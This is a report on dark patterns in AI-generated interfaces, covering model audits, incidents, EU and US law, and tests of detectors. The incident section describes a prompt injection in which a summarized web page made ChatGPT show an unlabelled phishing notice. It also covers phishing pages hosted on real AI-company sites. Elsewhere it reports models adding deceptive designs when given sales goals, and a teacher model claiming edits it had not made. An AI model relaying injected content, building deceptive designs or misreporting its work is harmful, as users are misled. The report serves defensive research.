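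The researchers suggest that AI companies could include such values in every request for an interface, so that users wouldn't need to add them. This would take little effort and would reach people who have never heard of dark patterns. But it might not be enough when a customer also asks for more sales, and neither study tested a prompt that combined the values with a business goal.

### Training data and stated goals

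The usual explanation for dark patterns in generated interfaces is that models learned them from the web. In *Vibe-Coding or Vibe-Shifting?*, a research plan published in June 2026, Lin argues that a model trained on deceptive websites may treat their tricks as standard or even ideal solutions. Krauß and colleagues compare this with how human designers copy successful sites without always recognizing what they are copying.

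*Dark Patterns at Scale* found that popular online shops were more likely to use dark patterns than less popular ones, so the sites that others imitate most may also be among the worst examples. It also identified 22 outside companies that supplied shops with ready-made dark patterns, so the same design can spread to many sites.

They also found that 157 of the 393 countdown timers were false, because the timer restarted or the offer continued after the timer ran out. Somebody has to return to the page later to discover this, as the researchers' program did every four hours for five days. A model that learns from a single copy of the page usually can't tell a real timer from a false one. It may learn that deal banners have timers without learning that the deal is supposed to end.

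The training-data explanation fits the dark patterns that appeared without any business goal, in 52.5% of components in one audit and 6 of 20 pages in the other. But neither team examined the models' training data or compared a model trained on deceptive shops with one trained on honest ones. The companies also train their models on people's ratings of answers, and raters who prefer bold, colourful pages could have a similar effect.

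The evidence for the effect of stated goals is better, since Chen and colleagues changed only the goal. The ChatGPT sessions also suggest this effect, but they had no comparison group that asked for two rounds of changes without a business goal, so it's unclear how many dark patterns would have appeared simply because ChatGPT kept adding to the page.

The two explanations are compatible, because a model asked for more sign-ups can pursue that goal with methods it learned in training. It probably learned these methods from marketing advice as well as shop pages, since ChatGPT could name the psychological principle behind many of its changes. Removing deceptive pages from the training data might therefore not be enough to prevent deceptive designs. Krauß and colleagues suggest removing all knowledge of how interfaces influence behaviour, but they acknowledge that this would also make models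 worse at designing accessible and inclusive pages.

### Newer models and app builders

The first audit used GPT-4o and the second used models from 2025 or earlier. AI companies have since released several newer generations. These may follow instructions more closely, which could help when a prompt lists values and do harm when it sets a sales target. Gemini's results in the second audit at least show that a model can produce dark patterns at a high rate and still respond well to instructions against them.

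Many people now make interfaces with app builders, which add their own instructions and ready-made components to the underlying model, so an audit of the model alone may not describe the interfaces these tools produce. Lin plans to test three of them, Cursor, v0 and Framer AI, with 50 designs per tool for each of four kinds of prompt, or 600 in total. One kind openly asks for the most difficult cancellation process possible, which would show whether the tools ever refuse. The plan contains no results yet.

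Lin would also score each dark pattern by the harm it could do. A message that shames people for declining scores 1, hidden terms or a process that wastes people's time scores 3, and a trick that directly costs them money scores 5. A tool's total is

Σ fᵢ × sᵢ,

where fᵢ is the number of dark patterns at severity level i and sᵢ is the score for that level. Five shaming messages would count as much as one item slipped into a shopping cart. The weights are a matter of judgment, but they would at least stop a bright button from counting as much as an unwanted subscription.

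The plan would probably miss some misleading interfaces. Software would screen every design for faint text, unequal buttons and suspicious phrases, and people would review only the designs it flagged. A design with two clear, equal buttons whose labels had been swapped would probably never reach a reviewer.

Irmak's master's thesis, *Design and Development of a Framework for Evaluating AI-Generated User Interfaces* (2026), compares three other app builders: Bolt, Lovable and Replit. The evaluation applies six rules on accessibility, six on usability and three on ethical design. It separates confirmed violations from possible risks and from rules that can't be checked with the material available, such as a screenshot without the code. In one example, it found text with too little contrast in a page from Bolt and produced a prompt to correct it. The next version of the page passed that rule.

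This separation would also be useful in audits of misleading interfaces. The accurate verdict on a static "Cancel membership" button is that nobody can tell yet whether it works. To find out, an auditor would need to press the button in a working version, using a test account, and check whether the payments stop.

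## Incident reports and enforcement cases

Audits like these can find a misleading interface before anyone acts on it. Public evidence of what happens afterwards comes mostly from security researchers, who report attacks that exploit an assistant's window, and from regulators, who sue companies over interfaces the companies designed. Few of these cases involve a button that a model is known to have written, but they involve the same harm, because people acted, or could have acted, on a false belief about what was on the screen.

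### False notices in an assistant's replies

*ChatGPhish*, a May 2026 report by the security company Permiso, describes tests in which ChatGPT summarized a web page. ChatGPT wrote a normal summary, then added a false notice about a new device on the user's account, with a link. The notice came from the web page, but ChatGPT displayed it in the same style as the summary and didn't label its source, so a user could easily have taken it for a warning from OpenAI.

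Another version had a QR code instead of a link, which gets around some familiar precautions. On a computer, a user can hover over a link to see its address, and a password manager may refuse to fill in a password on an unfamiliar site. These computer protections don't help when the user scans the code with a phone.

Permiso demonstrated this on pages it had prepared. It reported no real victims and didn't test whether people believed the notice. The report is therefore good evidence that ChatGPT could display such notices, but not of how many people would click on them.

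Permiso reported the problem to OpenAI on 29 April through Bugcrowd, a service that handles vulnerability reports. OpenAI replied the next day that it couldn't reproduce the problem from the details given. Permiso sent a fuller report on 1 May, which was first marked "Not Applicable" and later marked as a duplicate of an earlier report. The duplicate status implies that somebody else had already reported something similar, but not that OpenAI intended to fix it. Permiso's timeline ends on 29 May and lists no fix.

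The title of Permiso's first report mentioned XSS, the script attack that sanitizers are meant to stop. The title of the second report mentioned phishing and data leakage instead, which fits the demonstrations better because neither the notice nor its link needs a script.

In March, Permiso showed that an email could influence Microsoft Copilot's summary of it, according to The Hacker News (2026). The same article describes a flaw in BrowserOS, an open-source browser with a built-in AI agent, that allowed a misleading summary to persuade users to approve an authorization request. The developers fixed the flaw in version 0.32.0. Users may approve even an accurately worded request if they have just read a false explanation of it.

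### Attacks on real users

Criminals have also put misleading pages on AI companies' own websites. *LLMShare* (Maharaj, 2026) describes a fake outage notice at a genuine chatgpt.com address. The notice cited heavy traffic and offered the desktop app as an alternative. Its download button led to a counterfeit OpenAI download page that delivered malware.

The attackers made the notice with a ChatGPT feature that displays code as a finished page, then shared the page publicly. The notice consisted of HTML and CSS, so a filter that looked only for scripts would probably have passed it. Many people arrived through search advertisements, and checking the address wouldn't have helped them because it was real. Two buttons at the top, "Show code" and "Remix with ChatGPT", were the main sign that the notice wasn't official. Maharaj's employer, Push Security, detected the page at several of its customers,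 but Maharaj doesn't say how many victims there were or include a response from OpenAI.

*The AI Attack Surface*, by another security company, Huntress, reports a similar attack through Claude, Anthropic's assistant. In July 2026, people searching for Claude's desktop app found a fake download page on the real claude.ai site. The page was an Artifact, a piece of content that Claude generates and a user can publish. The attack affected more than 29 organizations. Anthropic displays the disclaimer "Content is user-generated and unverified" on every such page. It evidently didn't stop everyone, but nobody knows how many people it did stop. The page was gone by 22 July, after Huntress reported it, but Huntress continued to see infections from the outside website the page had linked to.

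In September, attackers used a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that a user sets up with their own instructions. They called it "Plus 5.6" and made it look like ordinary ChatGPT. It displayed a "Service Availability Notice" and sent people to a supposed backup site, where a false security check led them to install malware. Palmer (2026) reports in *Attackers Combine ChatGPT Feature Abuse With ClickFix to Deliver RAT* that Huntress linked at least 40 infections to the campaign. OpenAI had taken the custom GPT down by 25 September, but the researchers soon found another from the same campaign.

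These figures can't show how often assistants mislead people. Nobody has published the number of people who saw the "Plus 5.6" notice, so 40 infections could mean it fooled most of 50 visitors or very few of 50,000. The companies that reported the attacks also mainly see their own customers' computers, and they sell protection against such attacks, which gives them a reason to publicize the most alarming ones.

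The type of harm also affects which cases become public. Security companies can find the traces that malware leaves, but a customer who presses a mislabelled "Keep membership" button leaves only an ordinary click. All three attacks were deliberate deceptions. The absence of similar reports about models' unintended mistakes is weak evidence that such mistakes are rare, because few people can notice them.

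### CWE-451 and harm without code

The Common Weakness Enumeration, maintained by the nonprofit MITRE, listed this kind of fault as CWE-451 long before chatbots. The entry covers interfaces that let someone hide or fake important information or its source. ChatGPhish fits because the notice falsely appeared to come from OpenAI.

The entry describes several forms of the fault. A program may show the wrong status, such as "secure" for an unsafe connection. Something else on the screen may cover the information, as in clickjacking. An icon may make a program look like a picture, or a file name may be so long that the part identifying the file as a program runs off the edge of the window. An indicator may also change too late, so the user sees the old status after the new one has taken effect.

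None of these forms requires an attacker to run code inside the interface, because the harm comes from what the user does next. Software companies treat such faults as vulnerabilities. Google's release notes for Chrome, for example, regularly list fixes for "incorrect security UI" alongside fixes for memory errors. A developer therefore can't reasonably dismiss a false label as outside the scope of security just because the payload contains no exploit.

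But listing CWE-451 as a weakness doesn't oblige anyone to fix a particular fault, and people can disagree about which information is "critical". CWE-451 also fits badly when a company deceives its own customers on purpose. If a company swaps the labels in its cancellation dialog to keep people paying, the software works as the company intended, so nobody inside has a reason to file a bug report and customers have to rely on consumer law.

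### FTC v. Amazon

The largest US case of this kind concerned Prime, Amazon's paid membership. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sued Amazon in June 2023, alleging that it had enrolled millions of people without their consent and made it hard for them to cancel. People designed Prime's screens, so the case is not evidence of how models behave, but the screens closely resemble the cancellation dialogs in the audits.

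The button for declining Prime could read "No, I don't want Free Shipping". Pressing it did decline Prime, so the label wasn't simply false, but it described the choice as giving up a benefit and didn't mention a subscription. A shopper who wanted free delivery for a single order could have avoided the button without realizing that the alternative was a membership with recurring charges.

Amazon called its membership cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's long poem about the Trojan War. According to Vice, the FTC counted four pages, six clicks and fifteen options in the process, compared with one or two clicks to join. The FTC said in its announcement of the lawsuit that several of the pages presented offers to continue the membership. Amazon pointed out that customers could also cancel through customer service or an online chat.

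One allegation closely resembles a label–action mismatch. A button read "End Membership", but it only took the customer to the start of the Iliad cancellation process. A customer who pressed it and closed the window would have gone on paying, perhaps believing they had cancelled. Amazon could argue that people expect a confirmation page after such a button, and many probably do.

Internal documents, an important part of the FTC's case, frequently referred to "accidental" sign-ups, according to a summary by the law firm Willkie (2025). In one document, somebody called leading customers to unwanted subscriptions "an unspoken cancer", according to the FTC. The FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2023) alleges that executives slowed or rejected changes that would have made cancelling simpler, because the changes hurt the company's profits. Vice also cites a press report, based on leaked documents, that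 cancellations fell by 14% after Amazon introduced Iliad, though that figure doesn't show how much of the fall was due to deception and how much to friction.

Courthouse News' *Judge deals Amazon costly defeat ahead of FTC trial* (2025) reports that Judge John Chun found Amazon had broken the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA) by collecting payment details before disclosing Prime's terms. ROSCA requires sellers to disclose a recurring subscription's terms before taking payment details, get informed consent and offer a simple way to stop the charges. Chun also ruled that two executives with authority over the enrolment and cancellation screens would be personally liable for any violations the FTC proved. He left the question of whether Iliad was "simple" for the trial because the evidence conflicted.

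In September 2025, Amazon settled the case over its Prime subscriptions for $2.5 billion, before the trial reached a verdict and without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, add a clear button for declining Prime, and let customers cancel easily by the same method they used to join. The settlement lasts ten years, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Pay $2.5 Billion Over Prime Subscriptions*.

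Refunds were still going out a year later. Lake reports in *Amazon is cutting checks to millions of customers* that a revised order raised the maximum payment from $51 to $200 and made the remaining payments automatic. The FTC (2026) announced additional payments that September.

The FTC estimated that unwanted enrolment or delayed cancellation had affected 35 million people. The refunds would come to about $43 each if shared equally. But the estimate combines people who didn't know they had joined with people who knew and couldn't easily leave, so it doesn't measure how many people held a false belief. The case also can't show how common such designs are, since regulators choose cases for their size and the strength of the evidence. The audits and website surveys are better sources for that.

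### European rules

EU law has no single test for deceptive interfaces. Three laws cover most of the ground:

| Law | Whom it binds | Main test |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Online platforms, except small ones | The interface deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Businesses that deal with consumers | The practice misleads the average consumer and is likely to change a decision about a purchase or contract |
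| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Those who supply or use AI systems | The system uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm |

Article 25 has the broadest wording of the three, and it doesn't require proof that anyone meant to deceive. It names three practices on which the European Commission may issue guidance: making one choice more prominent, repeatedly asking people to reconsider a choice, and making it harder to leave a service than to join it. Iliad seems to be an obvious example of the last.

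However, Article 25 doesn't apply to practices that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or the EU's data protection law already covers. Most subscription dialogs and cookie banners therefore fall under those older laws. Amazon's European cancellation process, for example, fell under consumer law. After talks with the Commission, Amazon agreed in 2022 to let EU customers cancel Prime in two clicks, three years before the American settlement and without a fine.

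The Commission applied Article 25 in December 2025, when it fined the social network X €120 million for several violations. One concerned X's blue "verified" mark, which anyone could buy without X meaningfully checking who was behind the account. The mark worked as X had programmed it, but the Commission objected to what users would believe when they saw it.

Article 25 may not cover many generated interfaces because it applies only to platforms, which the Act defines as services that store information for their users and distribute it to the public. A published Claude Artifact plausibly fits that definition, but a calculator that a chatbot writes in a private conversation probably doesn't. A gym's own website isn't a platform either, although consumer law still applies to it.

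The AI Act applies to AI systems directly, but its test is harder to meet. An unwanted month of membership is unlikely to count as significant harm to one person, though a false button that led someone to lose their savings might. The Act refers to "purposefully" manipulative or deceptive techniques, but according to the Commission's guidelines of February 2025, a system can use manipulative techniques that no person intended, for example because it learned them from its training data. Learning from training data is also the usual explanation for the dark patterns in the audits. The Act's separate transparency rules require companies to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, but not to make sure that its buttons are labelled correctly.

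The Commission has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act to fill gaps in consumer law, with rules on dark patterns and hard-to-cancel subscriptions. It held a public consultation in 2025 and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must then agree on a text, so the act doesn't yet bind any company.

### Who answers for an interface a model wrote

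The law is clearest for a company that shows a misleading interface to its own customers. Under the FTC's long-standing policy, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent. California's privacy regulations similarly treat a business's intent as a factor, but not a decisive one, in judging whether an interface is a dark pattern. A gym that publishes a dialog with swapped labels can't escape these rules by showing that a model generated it.

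In *UPC Magyarország* (2015), the EU's highest court ruled on a very similar mistake. A cable company gave a customer the wrong end date for his billing period. He relied on it when he cancelled and had to pay for a few extra days. The company argued that the error was isolated. The court held that wrong information given to a single consumer can be a misleading commercial practice, even if the company didn't intend to mislead him. The ruling is particularly relevant to pages that a model writes for one person, because no other customer may see the same error.

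A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline argued in effect that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$800, including interest and fees. The chatbot's answer had linked to the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another. The small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts, but few lawyers would have expected the airline's argument to succeed.

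To obtain a civil penalty under ROSCA, the FTC still has to show that the company knew, or should have known from the circumstances, that its conduct was unlawful. Amazon's documents were valuable for this reason. A company that generates its dialogs with a model may have no meeting records or rejected designs to disclose. The main evidence could then be its instructions to the model, such as "reduce cancellations", and the complaints it ignored. A regulator would need the company to have kept those instructions and a copy of each dialog.

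The model supplier's responsibility is less settled. One argument for holding it responsible is that a small business can't inspect or retrain the model, while the supplier can test it on thousands of cancellation dialogs and correct a general tendency to mislead. The argument against is that the supplier doesn't know what the business's server does when somebody presses a button, so it often can't tell whether the button's label is true. A reasonable division would hold the supplier responsible for misleading tendencies that appear across many customers, and the business responsible for the particular dialog it displays. No general rule of EU or US law currently divides responsibility this way.

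The legal position is different when the supplier shows the interface in its own assistant. With "Plus 5.6", an outsider wrote the instructions, and OpenAI could argue that it only hosted them. EU law generally protects a host that doesn't know about illegal content and removes it promptly after learning of it. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from most liability for information that someone else provides. But it doesn't protect a company that helped to create the information, and a company arguably does so when its model writes a notice from an outsider's instructions. ChatGPhish is a harder case because the false notice came from a web page and the user had asked only for a summary.

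New EU product liability rules apply to products sold from 9 December 2026 and explicitly include software. They cover the destruction of personal data, so they could help someone if a defective app's "Keep files" button deletes their family photos. They don't cover purely financial losses, so a customer who keeps paying for a membership after pressing a false "Cancel membership" button would have to rely on consumer or contract law.

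## Tests of automatic detectors

When a model writes a new page for every user, the company responsible can't have someone read each one, so researchers have built programs that check interfaces automatically. Some look for attacks in payloads, and others look for dark patterns on finished pages. Few tests of these programs include a button with a false label, so a high score isn't necessarily good evidence that a program can detect misleading interfaces.

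Most of the tests use the same measures. Recall (R) is the share of bad cases that a detector catches, precision (P) is the share of its alarms that are right, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. A detector can reach perfect recall by flagging everything, so researchers often report

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

which is high only when precision and recall are both high.

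### What a detector can examine

| Input | What it contains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Payload | Labels, components and often the name of each button's action | The final appearance, and what the server does |
| Page structure | The browser's tree of elements, with their text and styles | Words inside pictures, and often the effect of a click |
| Screenshot | Roughly what the user sees | Actions, closed menus and other screens |
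| Recorded steps | A series of pages and the clicks between them | Paths nobody took, and anything that happens after the recording |

An application can check a payload before drawing anything and block it if it is bad. A payload may also contain both a button's label and the name of its action, which would let a detector compare them.

A detector can't identify swapped labels from a screenshot alone. The plain cancellation dialog has "Cancel membership" on the left and "Keep membership" on the right. Swapping the labels puts "Keep membership" on the left, but an honest designer could also have put it there. The misleading dialog and the honest one produce identical screenshots, so the detector must give the same verdict on both.

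A tester, or a program acting as one, could expose the swap by pressing "Cancel membership" in a test account, recording the steps, and checking whether the membership had ended. This takes much longer than examining a picture of the interface.

### AegisUI

In *AegisUI*, Uddin and Hajira (2026) tested detectors on payloads similar to A2UI's. They found no public collection of harmful payloads, so they generated 4,000 artificial payloads, all of which passed schema validation. Of these, 3,000 were harmless screens for booking, shopping, data dashboards, forms and workflow approvals.

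The researchers made the other 1,000 by altering harmless payloads. In 258 of them, steps happened in the wrong order, such as an approval before the user had entered the required information. Another 232 had extra fields for passwords or card numbers, and 228 connected a display to private data, such as a social security number. In 207, a button with a harmless label performed a destructive action, such as deleting an account. The remaining 75 had many unnecessary layers and components.

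A program then reduced each payload to 18 numbers, called features. Eight describe the payload's structure, such as the number of components and how deeply they are nested. Five describe wording and other content, three describe connections to data, and two describe timing.

Uddin and Hajira compared three detectors that use these features. An Isolation Forest looks for payloads that are unlike the rest and needs no labelled examples. An autoencoder is a small neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct harmless payloads, so a payload that it reconstructs badly is suspicious. A Random Forest combines the votes of many decision trees, 400 in this case, which learn from labelled examples of good and bad payloads. The researchers used 3,200 payloads for training and 800 for testing:

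| Detector | Bad payloads caught (of 200) | False alarms (of 600) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation Forest | 87 | 28 | 0.757 | 0.435 |
| Autoencoder | 147 | 39 | 0.790 | 0.735 |
| Random Forest | 148 | 3 | 0.980 | 0.740 |

The Random Forest was clearly the best, but training it requires examples of attacks, which a new application doesn't have. The autoencoder caught almost as many bad payloads after training only on harmless ones. Uddin and Hajira reasonably consider this the more practical result, although 39 false alarms would be a nuisance if the application blocked every flagged payload.

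### Why changed labels were the hardest to catch

The Random Forest caught every payload with an abnormal layout, and it caught phishing forms reliably because they contained words such as "password". Most of the 52 bad payloads it missed had changed labels or leaked data. Uddin and Hajira don't give a separate recall for payloads with changed labels. If the test set had the same mix of attacks as the whole collection, it contained about 41 of these payloads, so the detector could have missed nearly all of them and still had an overall recall of 0.740.

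Only one of the 18 features compares labels with actions. It is

s = m / n,

where m is the number of buttons that pair a harmless-sounding label with a risky action and n is the number of components. If one button is false in a payload with 20 components, s is 1/20, or 0.05. In the largest payload, which had 85 components, it would be about 0.01. The other features hardly change, because the altered payload has the same number of components in the same arrangement.

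Uddin and Hajira attribute the misses to this dilution, but it may not fully explain them. Decision trees divide payloads at thresholds, so they could separate even a score of 0.01 from the harmless payloads if those all scored exactly zero. Probably either some harmless payloads also scored above zero, or the feature missed some of the false labels.

The cancellation dialog would be even harder to detect. Swapping its two labels doesn't change the average label length or the payload's size. The mismatch score might count the "Keep membership" button that ends the membership. But it wouldn't count the "Cancel membership" button, which only closes the dialog and keeps customers paying against their wishes, because the score covers only risky actions behind harmless labels.

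A detector could avoid the dilution by judging each button separately and flagging the payload if any button looks wrong. Uddin and Hajira plan to try a model that examines individual components and their connections. That model would still need to recognize which labels fit which actions, and the wording in real applications is far more varied than in these artificial payloads. They didn't test against attackers who know the 18 features and try to avoid them.

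### Why most alarms could be false

A quarter of AegisUI's payloads were bad, which is probably far more than a normal application would encounter. The proportion of bad cases, or base rate, has a large effect on precision. If b is the base rate and F is the false-positive rate, then

P = bR / (bR + (1 − b)F).

Suppose an application uses the Random Forest to check a million payloads, 1,000 of which are bad. The detector would catch 740 of the bad ones. Its false-positive rate in the test was 3 in 600, or 0.5%, so it would also flag 4,995 of the 999,000 harmless payloads. Only about 13% of its alarms (740 of 5,735) would be correct, compared with 98% in the test. The autoencoder had a false-positive rate of 6.5%, so only about 1% of its alarms would be correct.

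Three false alarms are also too few to measure the false-alarm rate well. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 1.5%. Roughly 40% of the alarms would be right at the lowest rate, and roughly 5% at the highest.

A detector with 13% precision can still be useful. Reviewers who read the 5,735 flagged payloads would find 740 of the 1,000 bad ones without looking at the other 994,265. But if the application automatically blocked every flagged payload, it would block almost seven harmless ones for every bad one, and users would probably notice.

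The figure of one in 1,000 is an assumption, and it suits deliberate attacks better than dark patterns. *Dark Patterns at Scale* found dark patterns on 11.1% of the shopping websites it examined. If bad payloads were that common and the error rates stayed the same, about 95% of alarms would be correct. Developers therefore need to estimate how common a problem is in their own application before they decide what an alarm should do.

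### An agent that audits privacy requests

California law lets residents ask companies for the personal data those companies hold about them. In *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits*, Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand (2026) tested whether an AI agent could find dark patterns in these request processes on 456 websites of data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal data. The agent used GPT-5 to control a browser and received screenshots and the page structure. It went through each process up to the final step but didn't submit a request.

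The researchers first labelled 100 of the sites by hand. Two annotators separately labelled 20 sites and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They discussed their differences, labelled another 20 and reached 0.74. One of them then labelled the remaining 60 alone.

Given only definitions of the dark patterns, the agent had an F1 of 60.5%. Telling it to act as an auditor raised recall but lowered precision, since it flagged dark patterns more readily. Adding worked examples and step-by-step reasoning raised F1 to 80.7%. Some of that gain may not carry over to other websites, because the researchers based many of the examples on the same 100 sites used in the test.

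With the best instructions, the results varied widely between patterns:

| Pattern | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding steps | 95.2% | 90.9% | 93.0% |
| Visual prominence | 84.0% | 100.0% | 91.3% |
| Creating barriers | 91.3% | 85.7% | 88.4% |
| Feedforward ambiguity | 94.1% | 76.2% | 84.2% |
| Information without context | 93.3% | 75.7% | 83.6% |
| Conflicting information | 95.7% | 71.0% | 81.5% |
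| Privacy mazes | 61.5% | 72.7% | 66.7% |
| Hidden information | 85.0% | 40.5% | 54.8% |

The agent did best when the evidence, such as an unnecessary form field, was on one screen. A privacy maze spreads instructions over several pages, none of which gives an overview. An example of hidden information is a section titled "California Privacy Rights" that leaves out one of the ways to make a request. To find these patterns, the agent has to combine details from different pages or notice that something is missing. Sun and colleagues suspect that it lost track of earlier pages, but didn't test this.

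Feedforward ambiguity is the most relevant category because it includes label–action mismatches, such as a link labeled as a way to request data that leads to a page for creating an account. The agent found 76.2% of the cases in this category and was rarely wrong when it reported one. This is the best evidence in any of these tests that software can find false labels on real websites. Unlike a screenshot detector, the agent can follow a link and compare the destination with the label. But because it never submitted a request, it couldn't detect a "Submit" button that did nothing.

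These scores cover only the runs the agent completed. The agent reported finishing 95% of the 100 labelled sites, but the researchers' stricter check lowered this to 87%. On the other 356 sites, the check lowered the figure from 89% to 79%. The main causes of failure were browser crashes and similar faults, security tests meant to block bots, and forms the agent couldn't fully open. If the failures on the labelled sites were spread evenly, the agent found about 66% of all ambiguous labels (0.87 × 0.762).

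Sun and colleagues counted a run as failed when the agent couldn't find any way to make a request, because they couldn't tell whether the site or the agent was at fault. Some of those sites may have hidden the request page especially well, so the scores could leave out some of the worst designs.

### Detectors that use screenshots

*50 Shades of Deceptive Patterns* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes DPGuard, a system that works from single screenshots. (A different Shi team studied manipulative chatbot replies.) An image classifier first classifies each screenshot as containing a dark pattern or not, and GPT-4o then labels the type of any pattern found. The researchers assembled 6,725 screenshots from apps and websites, about half of them harmless.

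When GPT-4o was asked to make the first decision itself, it had a precision of 0.38 and a recall of 0.80, compared with 0.86 and 0.88 for the classifier. The difference in precision is partly another base-rate effect. GPT-4o flagged about 25% of harmless screens, which is consistent with a precision of 0.38 only if about 16% of its test cases were deceptive, while the same calculation gives about 48% for the classifier. On an even mix of deceptive and harmless screens, GPT-4o's precision would have been 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.25), or 0.76, and the classifier's would have been 0.87.

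Identifying the type was harder. On mobile screens, DPGuard's F1 was 0.73 when every label was weighted equally, but 0.44 when every category was weighted equally. On websites, the figures were 0.50 and 0.34. Much of the gap between the two mobile scores comes from harmless screens, which make up over 40% of the mobile labels and on which DPGuard's F1 was 0.98. Even the lower figures may be too high, because the scores cover nearly every label in the dataset, probably including screens the classifier was trained on.

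The researchers removed "bait and switch" from their list of categories. Earlier studies had recorded only ten examples, all of which fitted other categories. This choice makes sense for a study of screenshots, but it leaves out the category closest to a false label. Ten examples are weak evidence that false labels are rare, because people who collect screenshots usually can't tell whether a label is false.

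*DeceptiLens* (Kocyigit, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) tested a detector that checks whether a screenshot contains one particular dark pattern. The detector used GPT-4o with definitions from published research. Fourteen experts did the same task, with three assigned to each screenshot.

The paper reports an overall accuracy of 90.5%, but this doesn't fit its other results. The three experts agreed on 71.6% of the screenshots, and the detector matched them on 88.7% of these. On the rest it matched the majority only 57.1% of the time, not much better than a coin toss. Together these give

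0.716 × 88.7% + 0.284 × 57.1% ≈ 80%.

Even 80% is a fairly good result for such a subjective task. Kocyigit and colleagues also found that the detector missed none of the dark patterns that all three experts had identified. But some experts objected that a screenshot often isn't enough to judge by. One pointed out that with a countdown timer, for example, "the AI cannot know if the claim is false or truthful".

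### Two scores to treat with caution

*Building UI/UX Dataset for Dark Pattern Detection* (2025) reports a score of 92.8% for how well an image model locates buttons, checkboxes, input fields, pop-ups and QR codes. Jang, Yoon and colleagues trained the model on 4,066 screenshots from 194 websites, and it can process about 40 pictures a second. It would label both a large green "Keep membership" button and an honest "Cancel membership" button as buttons. Locating these elements is a useful first step for a detector, but the score is no evidence that the model can recognize deception.

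*DarkPatternDetector*, from Pandey's *Emergent Dark Patterns in AI-Generated User Interfaces* (2026), tries to judge deception, and Pandey reports a precision of 0.91 and a recall of 0.88 on 2,100 webpages. Despite the paper's title, Pandey doesn't describe any of these pages as AI-generated. The paper also doesn't link to data or code that others could use to check the result. A recall of 0.88 means the tool missed 12% of the deceptive pages, but the paper's error analysis gives about 9%. The tool may work well, but these figures aren't enough to show it.

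### Training a model to find design faults

General-purpose models may do poorly at this task because nobody trained them for it. Mehta, Alse and colleagues (2026) trained a small vision-language model to check pages against 19 design principles. Five concern dark patterns, and the others concern accessibility, ease of use and layout. The model receives screenshots and the page's HTML, and reports whether the page violates each principle.

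*Learning to Detect UI Principle Violations via Reinforcement Learning* uses examples made by adding faults to pages that a model had written. A much larger "teacher" model edited each page to add one fault, such as a cancellation fee in tiny grey type. The system then rendered the page again, and the teacher compared the two versions to confirm that the fault was visible. This check was necessary because the teacher often reported success after adding only an invisible comment or a change too small to notice.

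The researchers then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and is trained to favour those that score well. They used F1 as the score because a model rewarded for simple accuracy could do well by calling everything harmless. After training on 9,251 pages, the small model's F1 on 500 new pages rose from 36% to 84%. Before training, it had relied on the HTML and largely ignored the pictures. It had also failed to give a readable answer for 20% of the pages, so part of the improvement came from learning to finish its answers in the required format.

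For the dark patterns, F1 changed as follows:

| Dark pattern | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Trick questions | 62% | 100% |
| Confirmshaming | 53% | 97% |
| Hidden costs | 77% | 97% |
| No visible way to cancel | 29% | 95% |
| Misdirection | 3% | 55% |

Misdirection means making the option that suits the company much more prominent, for example with a bright "Subscribe" button next to a barely visible "No thanks". Mehta and colleagues suggest that misdirection remained hard to detect because the model has to compare elements in screenshots reduced to 448 by 544 pixels. The high score for detecting missing cancellation options is encouraging, because a missing option can mislead users even if every label is true.

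The same teacher model added the faults and approved them, and no human checked the labels. The small model may have learned to recognize the teacher's habits as well as the faults. A perfect score on trick questions would be less surprising if the teacher tended to write the same kind of double negative. The researchers trained the model only once and didn't test whether the results hold for naturally occurring faults on real websites. They also excluded principles that depend on how a page behaves, so the test doesn't cover buttons whose actions don't match their labels.

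Mehta and colleagues suggest using the detector to train models that write interfaces, by rewarding pages in which it finds no faults. This could reduce common faults cheaply, but it could also teach the models to produce faults the detector misses. Misdirection would be an obvious risk.

### Automatic repair

Schäfer, Preuschoff and colleagues tried skipping detection in *Don't Detect, Just Correct* (2025). They gave GPT-4o a page's HTML with the instruction "Make that less manipulative", then fed the result back to it ten times. They repeated this process five times for each of 26 pages of their own, including four fair ones. Results were best after the third round.

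By then, GPT-4o had completely removed the manipulation in 45% of cases and partly removed it in another 24%. In 16% it broke the page. Sometimes it replaced one dark pattern with another. For example, after removing a message that shamed people for declining, it often made one button look greyed out. It also reversed the meaning of a trick question, so people who answered it would get the opposite of what they wanted.

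The researchers then wrote a longer prompt with 12 rules based on these mistakes. This raised complete removals to 72% and partial removals to 19%, and only 3% of pages ended up broken or with invented or altered facts. The 45% is therefore a fair measure of a four-word instruction but not of the best GPT-4o could do. However, two of the researchers rated the first set of pages together, while one rated the second set alone. The researchers also used the same pages to find the mistakes and to test the new rules, so the improvement may be smaller on other pages.

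Some of the remaining errors are serious because they can mislead users. GPT-4o occasionally added that a subscription could be cancelled at any time, with no evidence that this was true. The repair could therefore make a pushy page with no false statements misleading. Schäfer and colleagues also note that changes to the page probably can't fix deception that depends on the company's server. If a "Cancel membership" button sends a request that the server ignores, clearer wording might only make customers more confident that they have cancelled.

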